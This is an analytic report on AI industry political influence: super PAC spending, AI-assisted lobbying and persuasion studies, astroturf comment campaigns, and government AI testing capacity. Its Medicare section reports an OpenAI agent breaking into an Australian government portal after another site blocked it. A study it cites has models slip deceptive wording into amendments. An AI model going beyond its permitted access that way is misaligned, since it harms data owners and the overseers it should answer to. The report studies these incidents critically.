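Safe seats can also have close primaries. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* makes this point about three reliably Republican districts where Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million. In the late October count, Leading the Future had spent 79 per cent of its money on primaries and Public First 95 per cent, so the November results are a poor measure of what most of the money achieved. A better test would record the polls in each race before the adverts began, then compare the candidate's result with those of similar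 candidates whom nobody funded.

Losses need the same care, because a losing candidate might have done worse without the money. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. (Another press account gives just over $2 million, but only for the network's Republican super PAC.) She lost with 46.5 per cent of the vote in a heavily Republican state, but it was a very good year for Democrats, which commentators attributed largely to the Iran war and fuel prices.

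### The race for New York's 12th district

Alex Bores wrote New York's main AI safety law as a state legislator, then ran for Congress in a strongly Democratic Manhattan district. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him in the June primary. Public First spent about $15 million for him by its own figures, or $13.2 million according to the late October count. Bores lost with 35 per cent of the vote to the winner's 39.

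Leading the Future's win rate excludes this race because it counts only candidates the network supported. Yet nearly a quarter of the network's itemised spending went to defeating this candidate. His race also accounted for more than half of Public First's itemised spending.

It is uncertain whether the $8 million caused Bores's defeat. He lost by four points, so the adverts could have decided the race by moving just over two in every hundred voters from him to the winner, which is plausible for a campaign of this size. But his supporters had almost twice as much money, which should have offset at least some of the attack. The attacks also brought him attention and donations that an ordinary state legislator would not have had, so he might have finished further behind without them. The final result alone cannot settle the question, but polls from before and after each wave of adverts would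 help.

The victory also came with setbacks. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman cancelled a second $25 million donation after strong protests from OpenAI employees. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. Two politicians who wrote other state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

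### Why many of the adverts were not about AI

A super PAC that wants looser AI rules tries to elect its candidate with whatever message moves voters, which need not be about AI. Leading the Future attacked Bores over his past work at the data company Palantir because of its contracts with the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's backers, co-founded Palantir.

Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, so an advert praising a candidate for supporting the AI industry might have lost votes. Public First had public opinion on its side but also chose easier themes than AI. One of its adverts praised Senator Marsha Blackburn for her work on children's safety online.

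This makes the results harder to read as a public verdict on AI regulation, because voters who rejected Bores over immigration were not voting against regulation. Politicians, however, knew which industry had paid for the adverts and why, so they could take a completely different message from them than voters did.

### Spending as a threat

A legislator who writes an AI bill may attract an $8 million campaign against her in the next primary. Even if she thinks the chance is only one in fifty, she may decide that the bill is not worth the risk, particularly if AI is not her main concern. The network then gets what it wants without spending anything on her race, and her decision does not appear in FEC filings or roll-call votes.

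Sacha Haworth, who runs the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, told WIRED that Leading the Future set out to intimidate lawmakers in this way. Her group opposes the industry, so her account is not independent evidence. Fairshake set a precedent, and many people in Washington credit it with making Congress friendlier to cryptocurrency. But Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argues that this reputation was mostly marketing and that the evidence that Fairshake swung elections is weak. Even if that is right, a threat can still influence legislators who believe it.

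They may believe it less now. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told reporters after the election that members would fear angry voters more than pro-AI money. Leading the Future's support also did not guarantee that candidates would side with its donors. The group spent more than $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect. He then came out for state AI regulation that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's largest beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails.

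The network doesn't need a majority to stop or dilute a bill, though. A bill has to pass both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, so a few members who fear or support the network can be enough.

Deterrence is hard to observe, but an assessor can compare retiring members, who have nothing to fear from a super PAC, with colleagues who face a primary. If only those facing a primary stopped sponsoring AI bills after August 2025, or after the Bores race, that would support deterrence as the explanation. The assessor could then use shelved drafts, names removed from bills, and staff interviews to find out whether the threat of super PAC spending was the reason.

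### State campaigns and a ballot measure

Meta set up its own committees for state politics. The American Technology Excellence Project works in several states, while Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California focuses on that state. Forge the Future Project supports Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow supports Democrats. By early 2026 Meta had committed about $65 million to the effort. State races are a logical target for a company that dislikes state AI laws. They also cost much less than congressional races, so the same money can make up a larger share of the spending. Much of Meta's spending appears only in the records of individual states.

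In California, OpenAI turned to a ballot measure. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have strengthened protections for children who use AI chatbots. The bill's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, then proposed a ballot measure with similar rules. OpenAI responded with a competing measure, and in January 2026 the two organisations agreed on a joint version, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

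Several other advocacy groups objected that the compromise would shield AI companies from liability and weaken age checks. In February, the sponsors put the measure on hold and began negotiating with the state legislature. A new group, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, was meant to build support for this effort. OpenAI pledged $10 million and, as of April 2026, was its only funder. Some of the organisations the coalition approached said they had not known how involved OpenAI was, and at least two withdrew when they found out.

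OpenAI used money here to gain a role in drafting the rules and a friendlier messenger for them. It is fair to criticize the concealed funding whatever the rules contained. But the concealment does not establish capture, because the ballot measure never became law. To judge any later statute, an assessor would compare its text clause by clause with the vetoed bill and with Common Sense Media's first proposal, and ask who requested each change.

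### What a dollar of influence returns

The sums in this section look small beside what AI policy is worth to the companies. A simple formula shows why that need not mean the spending is unimportant:

return per dollar = (Δp × V) ÷ S

Here Δp is the change in the probability that a policy passes (or fails), V is what the policy is worth to the spender, and S is the amount spent. If a policy is worth $10 billion, one percentage point of probability is worth $100 million. A company that spent $20 million to gain that point would get back five dollars per dollar spent. At the same policy value, Leading the Future's $54 million would break even if it changed the probability by 0.54 percentage points.

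No one could detect such a small change by watching a single bill. The break-even calculation also has to count only what the policy is worth to the spender. If the policy is worth $10 billion to the whole industry but a group's donors receive only a tenth of that, their spending has to shift the odds ten times as much to break even. Opponents' spending may also cancel the change.

Estimates of the return on lobbying vary widely. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, studied a tax break passed by Congress in 2004, which temporarily cut the tax rate from 35 per cent to 5.25 per cent on foreign profits that American companies brought home. They found that companies that had lobbied for it saved more than $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying. Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*,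 studied all federal energy legislation in the Congress of 2007 and 2008. She found that lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy passed, but still estimated average returns above 130 per cent.

Most of the gap comes from Δp. The tax study compares the whole saving from a law that passed with the amount spent on lobbying, which in effect assumes that the law had no chance without lobbying. It also picks an unusually valuable law. Kang includes proposals that failed and estimates how much spending on both sides changed the odds. If lobbying had raised the tax break's chances by only one percentage point, the $220 would fall to $2.20, roughly similar to Kang's result.

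Kang's method is the better model for AI, because a company that wins one valuable exemption may have lobbied without success on twenty other bills. Her estimate covers lobbying by energy companies, not super PACs, so it does not transfer directly. But it suggests that the spending in an AI company's filings can be well worth the money to the company even when it hardly ever decides the outcome, so a high return on lobbying is not in itself evidence of control over policy.

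## Measuring what AI adds to persuasion and lobbying work

A group with enough money can hire lobbyists, buy adverts and send out canvassers without using AI. To measure what AI adds, an assessor has to compare what the group achieved with AI to what it would have achieved on the same budget without it. The difference varies between four uses: tracking bills and drafting amendments, writing to officials, producing public comments in bulk, and persuading voters or donors in conversation.

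### Tracking bills and drafting amendments

Before a company can lobby on a bill, someone has to notice that the bill affects it. John Nay's *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023) tested whether a language model could identify such bills. Nay gave the model a summary of a bill in the US Congress and a company's description of its own business, and asked whether the bill was relevant to the company. If the model answered yes, it drafted a letter to the bill's sponsor arguing for changes.

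Nay checked the answers on 485 pairs of bills and companies. A program that always answered "not relevant" would have been right 70.9 per cent of the time, so a score in the seventies is weak evidence of skill. A lobbyist also loses more by missing an important bill than by reading an irrelevant one, so the share of relevant bills that a system finds is a better measure.

Later work tested models on both judging relevance and drafting. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models, adopted Nay's relevance task and noted that companies could probably get better results by adding their internal data. If so, a company with good records has an edge over a rival that uses the same model without them. *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (2024) tested drafting. One model wrote amendments that secretly favoured a company, and another tried to detect the benefit.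 In one example, the drafting model replaced "cardiovascular diseases", the company's speciality, with "regenerative medicines", which doctors also use against those diseases. The new wording would still have benefited the company without pointing to it.

These experiments used models that are now far out of date, and none of them measured whether a legislature changed a law. AI adds cheap labour here. A large company already pays people to read bills, so it may gain less than a small charity that could never afford to. An assessor can check this by comparing the number of bills a group tracked and amendments it proposed per dollar spent on lobbying, before and after it adopted AI.

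### Writing to officials

In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether state legislators would treat AI-written letters like letters from people. Students wrote advocacy letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes, and the researchers used these as examples for GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model. According to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, they sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 legislators, half written by students and half by GPT-3.

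Legislators replied to AI-written and human-written letters at nearly the same rate. In their account for Brookings, Kreps and Kriner report an overall difference of only 2 per cent, with no difference on three of the six issues. Models write much better now, so officials are even less likely to spot an AI letter by its style.

A reply shows only that somebody in the office thought the letter worth answering, not that the legislator reconsidered a vote. The experiment also compared AI with students rather than professional lobbyists. AI makes it affordable to tailor letters to the district and voting record of each of 7,000 legislators, which would have been too expensive to do by hand, but the experiment did not test whether tailored letters persuade officials better than one good standard letter.

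### Public comments in bulk

Agencies often have to invite public comments before they adopt a rule. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, was about to vote on fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. It usually gets a handful of comments on an agenda item. This time it received more than 20,000 emails against the proposal through CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform. The board rejected the proposal seven to five.

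Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) reports that the agency's cybersecurity team wrote to a small sample of the emails' supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it. The agency concluded that it had too few replies to decide whether the comments were authentic.

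That conclusion was right, because even if the five were a random sample, three denials out of five would fit a true share of anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) accurately reports that a majority of respondents disowned the comments, but that majority was three people. An agency would need about 400 replies from a random sample to estimate the share within five percentage points.

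It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the campaign. CiviClick's chief executive told the newspaper after publication that AI did not write these letters, though other parts of the product use it. He had earlier said the company contacted over half a million people from its own database to get the 20,000 messages. If that is true, the database probably mattered more than the AI. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, did not say who had paid for it.

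Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, and two changed votes would have reversed the result. But the board was also under other pressure. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the board penalised gas appliances, and that about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs. Klink said that almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. An assessor would need to ask the seven members who voted no when they decided and what they had read by then. In March 2026 a group of state lawmakers asked California's Attorney General to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

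A similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area achieved less. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a software company that uses AI sent the regional air district at least 85 letters against a rule phasing out gas water heaters. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the same quarter, but the council did not say what the money was for. Ten residents said they never sent the letters that carried their names. The council denies using AI to send them, according to iEnergeia.gr's *Σκάνδαλο με επιστολές AI για τους θερμοσίφωνες αερίου*.

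The district's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year, to January 2028. The board went ahead with the rule in November 2026, and it takes effect in 2028, according to Canary Media's *Bay Area finalizes rules to boost heat-pump water heater adoption*. The opponents therefore got a delay at most, and the letters may not have caused it.

Both sponsors hired a vendor, as environmental groups also could, so neither campaign depended on a technical lead. If all sides do this, officials will probably stop treating mass email as a sign of public opinion. A resident with a real complaint could then lose her main way of being heard, while groups that can afford to send a lobbyist in person would lose little. Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, told the Los Angeles Times that AI risks degrading the connection between politicians and ordinary people.

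### Persuading people in conversation

The evidence that AI outperforms skilled humans is much stronger for one-to-one conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Participants were not told whether their partner was human.

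The best human persuaders could win £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and had weeks to prepare. The table shows the average shift in agreement compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
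| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters' improvement after coaching was small enough to be due to chance. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

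The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were false.

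If the number of claims explains most of the persuasive effect, the best model may add little, since any fast and fluent model can produce many claims. The experiments used models from several developers, including ChatGPT-4o from 2024, and a campaign's opponents could have paid to use all of them. A leading developer might still have a more persuasive model for a few months before open-weight models catch up, which could matter if an election falls in that period.

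The effects also faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their views again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This may not matter to a campaign that talks to voters in the last week before an election, but a company that wants lasting public support for a policy would have to repeat the conversation, and nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

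### From opinions to action

Politicians respond to people who do something, such as signing a petition or calling an office. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to British adults about eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signing only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

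The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was the best way to change their opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. Most of the increase in signing came from people who already supported the cause. Assessors therefore cannot use a test of how far an AI changes opinions to predict how well it would mobilise a company's sympathisers.

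Researchers paid the participants in both sets of experiments. Outside a study, most people would close the window long before the seventh minute, so a campaign's main cost is getting their attention.

### What it costs to move one person

The added effect of AI can be estimated by working out the cost per person moved with and without it:

cost per person moved = c ÷ e

Here c is the cost of reaching one person, and e is the share of people reached who change their view as a result. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) provides figures for both. In two survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos. In the first experiment, support for an immigration policy was about 13 percentage points higher immediately after people used the chatbot or watched the video,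 and about five points higher a month later.

The researchers then used adverts on Meta's platforms to recruit people to talk to a chatbot, which produced 55 conversations for $199.74. Computing added five cents per conversation, bringing the cost of each one, c, to $3.68. If e is 5 per cent, moving one person costs $74. Paid survey participants were cheaper, at $2.39 a conversation or $48 per person moved, but the survey platform had only about 110,000 active users in the United States.

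A YouTube advert costs about five cents per view at election-time prices. People pay less attention to adverts in real life than in a survey, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain outside a survey. The median answer was 14 per cent. They used the lowest answer, 1 per cent, which makes e 0.05 per cent and the cost $100. They made no such reduction to the chatbot's effect.

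| Share of the survey effect that survives | Adverts | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for adverts, 100% for the chatbot (the paper's assumption) | $100 | $48–74 |
| 14% for adverts, 100% for the chatbot | $7 | $48–74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $341–526 |

Under the paper's assumption, a group with $1 million could persuade 10,000 people with adverts or about 13,500 with a chatbot promoted on Meta, so AI adds about 3,500 people. Under the experts' median estimate, the same money spent on adverts would persuade about 140,000 people, far more than the chatbot would. The chatbot is cheaper per person persuaded only if adverts keep less than about 2 per cent of the effect they have in surveys. The chatbot's effect probably shrinks outside surveys too, but it should shrink less than an advert's because someone who types replies is paying attention. Chen and colleagues found that people who came through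 Meta engaged less than the survey participants did.

If a newer chatbot were twice as persuasive, its cost per person persuaded on Meta would fall from $74 to $37, still about five times the $7 for adverts. To match adverts, the chatbot would have to change the minds of more than half the people it talked to.

A campaign can replace these assumptions with its own data. It would not contact a random tenth of its contact list, survey everyone on the list a month later, and compare the two groups. An assessor with access to a group's records should ask whether it ran such a test, because a count of messages sent or conversations held does not measure e.

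### Reach through an assistant

A conversation in the Meta trial cost $3.68, of which $3.63 was spent attracting the user. A company that owns a popular assistant avoids that expense because its users start conversations themselves, sometimes about politics. With only five cents of computing to pay for, the cost per person persuaded would fall from $74 to $1 on the same assumptions. This existing user base is the main advantage a leading AI developer has that a rich oil company can't easily buy.

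Social power here means the ability to reach very large numbers of people and get some of them to act. ChatGPT has nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, so even a tiny shift in opinion among them could matter. If two million voters in a state asked an assistant about an election and its answers swayed 0.2 per cent of them, 4,000 votes would change, enough to decide a close race. This assumes that the answers all favour the same side and that voters do not hear the opposite from another assistant or from their friends.

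There is still little evidence that chatbots' ordinary answers shift political views. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies, including a preprint by Yousefi and Madsen on chatbots that nobody had instructed to persuade. To show that a company was using its assistant for political ends, rather than that the assistant had an unintended lean, an assessor would need internal instructions or answers that changed when the company's interests did.

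Developers can also exert influence less visibly by deciding what their models will refuse to argue. If every campaign uses models from the same few companies, those companies can favour one side without writing anything themselves, even when both sides have equal access. An assessor can test for this by asking each developer's assistant to argue for and against the same AI bills, at regular intervals and in several wordings, and comparing the results. If only one developer's assistant refused to argue for stricter liability, soon after that developer began lobbying against such a law, the refusal would deserve an explanation.

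### When a company mobilises its users openly

In March 2024, TikTok showed American users a message urging them to call Congress about a bill that would force its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or see it banned. Users flooded congressional offices with calls. A House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day, and the full House passed it 352 to 65 less than a week later. Supporters of the bill cited the calls as proof of the influence they feared.

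The bill already had strong support from both parties, so the calls may not have changed many votes in either direction. Still, the campaign failed to stop the bill, even though TikTok easily reached people and got them to act. Lawmakers could see who had organised the calls, and they were debating the company's power over its users.

An assistant could mobilise people much less visibly. When a user asks about a bill, it could offer to draft a letter to her representative, and thousands of users would then send differently worded letters with no sign of a common origin. The petition experiments suggest that this would work best on users who already agreed with the developer. Offering the same help to users on both sides would be a useful service, so a test should compare how often the assistant offers to draft a letter, and how good the drafts are, for users who agree with the developer and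 users who disagree.

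## Checking whether government can judge AI without the companies

An official who can test an AI system doesn't have to rely on a lobbyist's description of it. Most officials can't run such tests, and the companies that build the systems employ many of the people who can. An assessor therefore needs to find out which of the government's beliefs about AI its own staff have checked.

### How missing expertise becomes dependence

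The first problem is pay. In 2025, the ordinary US federal pay scale topped out at $195,200 in Washington. IFP, a think tank that has estimated the cost of the government's AI testing work, concluded that senior researchers would have to earn more than that. Anthropic has enough revenue per employee to offer them several times as much.

If few specialists join the government or stay in it, officials depend on what companies tell them. IFP says briefings on advanced AI are infrequent and describes them as "high-level and sanitized". IFP wants Congress to spend more, so it has a reason to emphasize the problem, but the events of spring 2026 support its account. After Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could find and exploit software flaws, the White House hurriedly set up a task force. The agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to the model weeks after its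 release.

In the last step, a company's description of a risk enters official documents because nobody in government has produced another one. An assessor can check for this by asking, for each factual claim in a ministerial brief, which official verified it and with what data.

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, predicted much of this. They expected that without public measurement, the information gap would widen, policymakers would be caught by surprise and legislate in a hurry, and companies would fund measurement schemes that suited them. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so at least one person at a leading developer was arguing for better-informed regulators. But Whittlestone and Clark asked only for information an ordinary customer could see, and tests before release require much more.

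### Three public bodies compared

The US testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its closest counterparts are the UK's AI Security Institute and the European Commission's AI Office.

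| | US centre | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | at most about 28 on its basic budget | more than 100 technical staff | more than 125 in 2025, many of them not testers |
| Yearly budget | $10–11 million, or $15 million with a loan | about $80 million | part of the Commission's budget |
| Pay | up to $195,200 on the ordinary scale | most technical offers £65,000–£145,000, plus pension | EU civil-service scales |
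| Legal right to see a model | none | none | yes, with fines for refusal |

The US staff figure is an estimate. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for 28 people if the centre bought no computing. Sources also give different budget figures. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives $10 million, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $11 million, and IFP adds half of a two-year loan of $10 million. ABC News puts the $10 million at about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget.

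The government has asked Congress for $28 million for the centre next year. IFP estimates that a minimal version would need $26 million and $84 million would cover everything the administration's AI plan assigns to it. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the centre a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

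UK AISI tells applicants that it adds a "technical talent allowance" to the civil-service base salary and can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs. Security checks still limit who it can hire, since the highest clearance usually requires ten years of recent residence in the UK.

The US centre has problems that money alone would not solve. ABC News reports that in 2026 one director lasted days and the next a few months, and that the head of NIST now fills in. Two unnamed former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this will soften findings about the industry, though others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

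The centre also has two jobs that can conflict. It is meant to test American models, but NIST also tasks it with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Wei and colleagues say one possible outcome of capture is that an agency with a dual mandate fulfils only half of it. To call this capture, an assessor would have to show that companies sought the second job and that the testing suffered as a result.

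### What the developer controls in a test before release

In a voluntary evaluation, the developer makes most of the decisions that determine what testers can find.

| Step | Who decides | What an assessor should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Offering the model | the developer | dates when staff began using it and when testers got it |
| Choosing the version | the developer | a list of changes between the tested and released versions |
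| Setting up access | mostly the developer | results with safeguards on and off |
| Running the tests | the testers | hours spent, and tests they dropped for lack of time |
| Discussing the results | both | the first draft and the final report |
| Publishing | depends on the agreement and the government | any clause that lets someone block publication |
| Releasing the model | the developer | changes it made because of the findings |

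President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for the models with the strongest cyber capabilities. Participating developers give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that the order cannot be used as authority for mandatory licensing.

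If testers receive a model on 1 October and the developer trains it further until 20 October, then releases it on 1 November, the test results describe an earlier version that no customer ever uses. The further training may have made the model safer, but only a second test would show that.

If a model scores badly on a hacking test, it may be unable to hack, or a filter may have blocked its answers. Testers need access to the model without the filter to tell which. They also need time to find the best set-up, because a model can do much more with the right tools.

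**Publication.** In the United States, the main obstacle to publication has been the government itself. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its evaluations. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when to share cyber assessments with developers and researchers. However, the centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the first press report of the order, so publication has not stopped completely.

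Press reports linked the publication order to national security. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers wanted to keep it quiet. Whatever the motive, outsiders now have to rely more on the developers' own test reports.

Outsiders can't easily check the government's tests either. The White House finalised the voluntary scheme in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

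### How many hours each model gets

An assessor can estimate how thoroughly an institute could test each model:

h = (N × H × s) ÷ M

Here N is the number of evaluators, H the hours each works in a year, s the share of that time spent on pre-release tests, and M the number of major releases a year. Suppose that evaluators work 1,500 hours a year and spend half of them on these tests, and that there are 30 major releases. A team of 20 then has 500 hours for each model, and a team of 100 has 2,500. One person can work about 150 hours in a 30-day window, so the smaller team can put three people on each model and the larger one about 17.

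The smaller team's average time per model overstates how much testing it can do in a busy month. It has about 1,250 hours a month for these tests, so if five models arrive in the same month, each gets 250. If the developer of one model then replaces the test version and the team has to repeat 100 hours of work, that leaves 150 hours for new work on that model. Software can run many tests automatically, but someone still has to read the model's working to see whether it solved a problem or exploited a badly written question.

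Developers can spend far more on the same kind of work. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing its records for misbehaving agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At $500,000 a day, the US centre's annual $10 million would last 20 days.

A small institute can get outside help with testing, but often from the industry. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a 600-question chemistry test, the first from its partnership with the US centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models often answered questions even when they recognised that the answer could be misused. That finding is unfavourable to the industry, but Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025, so an assessor should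 ask who at Meta, if anyone, can see questions meant to stay secret.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent turned to the Medicare portal after another health agency's website blocked it from getting non-public data. The portal held aggregate statistics, and neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the agent saw patient records.

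Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of messages tabled in parliament.

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal (18 June in the US) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, notices the email |
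| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out |

The government learned of the breach 84 days after it happened, and only because OpenAI told it by email. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to establish the facts first, and that waiting was a mistake.

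The company's wording also seems to have reached the minister. OpenAI's email reported "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". Eight days later, a ministerial brief reported no evidence that anyone had accessed "patient-level records, personal information, credentials or data". Read literally, the addition of "data" made the brief more reassuring than OpenAI's own account, which said that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings. The addition may just be loose drafting, but a minister who read only the brief could have thought that the model had accessed nothing.

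The government relied on OpenAI to tell it about the breach, but it could check at least part of the company's account. The agency's own testers confirmed the flaw, and its security staff searched their logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported. Australia's signals intelligence agency also questioned the company.

The government was not fully open either. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. Services Australia has also been slow to report its own data breaches, taking 50 days or more to notify the privacy regulator of 117 out of 165, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the Medicare breach to report it.

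Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case in Australia. The claim may well be true, but it is a company's report on its own records, so an assessor should treat it the same way as OpenAI's.

The breach led the government to plan stricter rules, which is evidence against capture, at least so far. In November it announced a dedicated AI safety regulator, mandatory incident reporting, and independent model assessments by the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI had said it would welcome mandatory reporting. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes the head of the Australian Computer Society asking where the people to do the work will come from.

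The United States has taken a softer approach. In October, NIST and two security agencies published ten practices for handling such incidents, including notifying the government. All ten are voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

The case also shows a gap in testing before release. The agent that broke in was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so an evaluation of the public version could have missed it.

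### What happened when Boeing did the regulator's checks

A government can have full legal authority over a product and still depend on the company's account of it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing employees handled much of the certification of the 737 MAX.

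The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could act at lower speeds, move the tail further and rely on a single sensor. Important FAA officials did not know the full extent of the change. Boeing asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. False sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

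In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA group that decided how much training airline crews needed. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud. Boeing withheld information, but the FAA also lacked the independent understanding of the software that might have exposed the omission.

The closest parallel with AI is the change to the 737 MAX after its first safety assessment. A developer that keeps training a model after the testers have finished creates the same risk, even if it hides nothing. AI testers at the US and UK institutes are in some ways worse off than the FAA, because they can't stop a release, whereas the FAA could refuse to certify the plane.

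The FAA had relied on manufacturers' staff for decades, and American air travel became extremely safe during that time, so the case does not show that delegation always fails. Boeing's engineers also knew the aircraft better than any official could. A regulator can still take work back if it has the people to do it, as the FAA did after the crashes when it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft.

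### Former employees and funded researchers

Governments often get AI expertise by hiring people from the industry. The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI and previously led OpenAI's governance team. UK AISI says its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. These people know how developers test models and what developers might leave out of a report, but they may also share the developers' assumptions about which risks matter.

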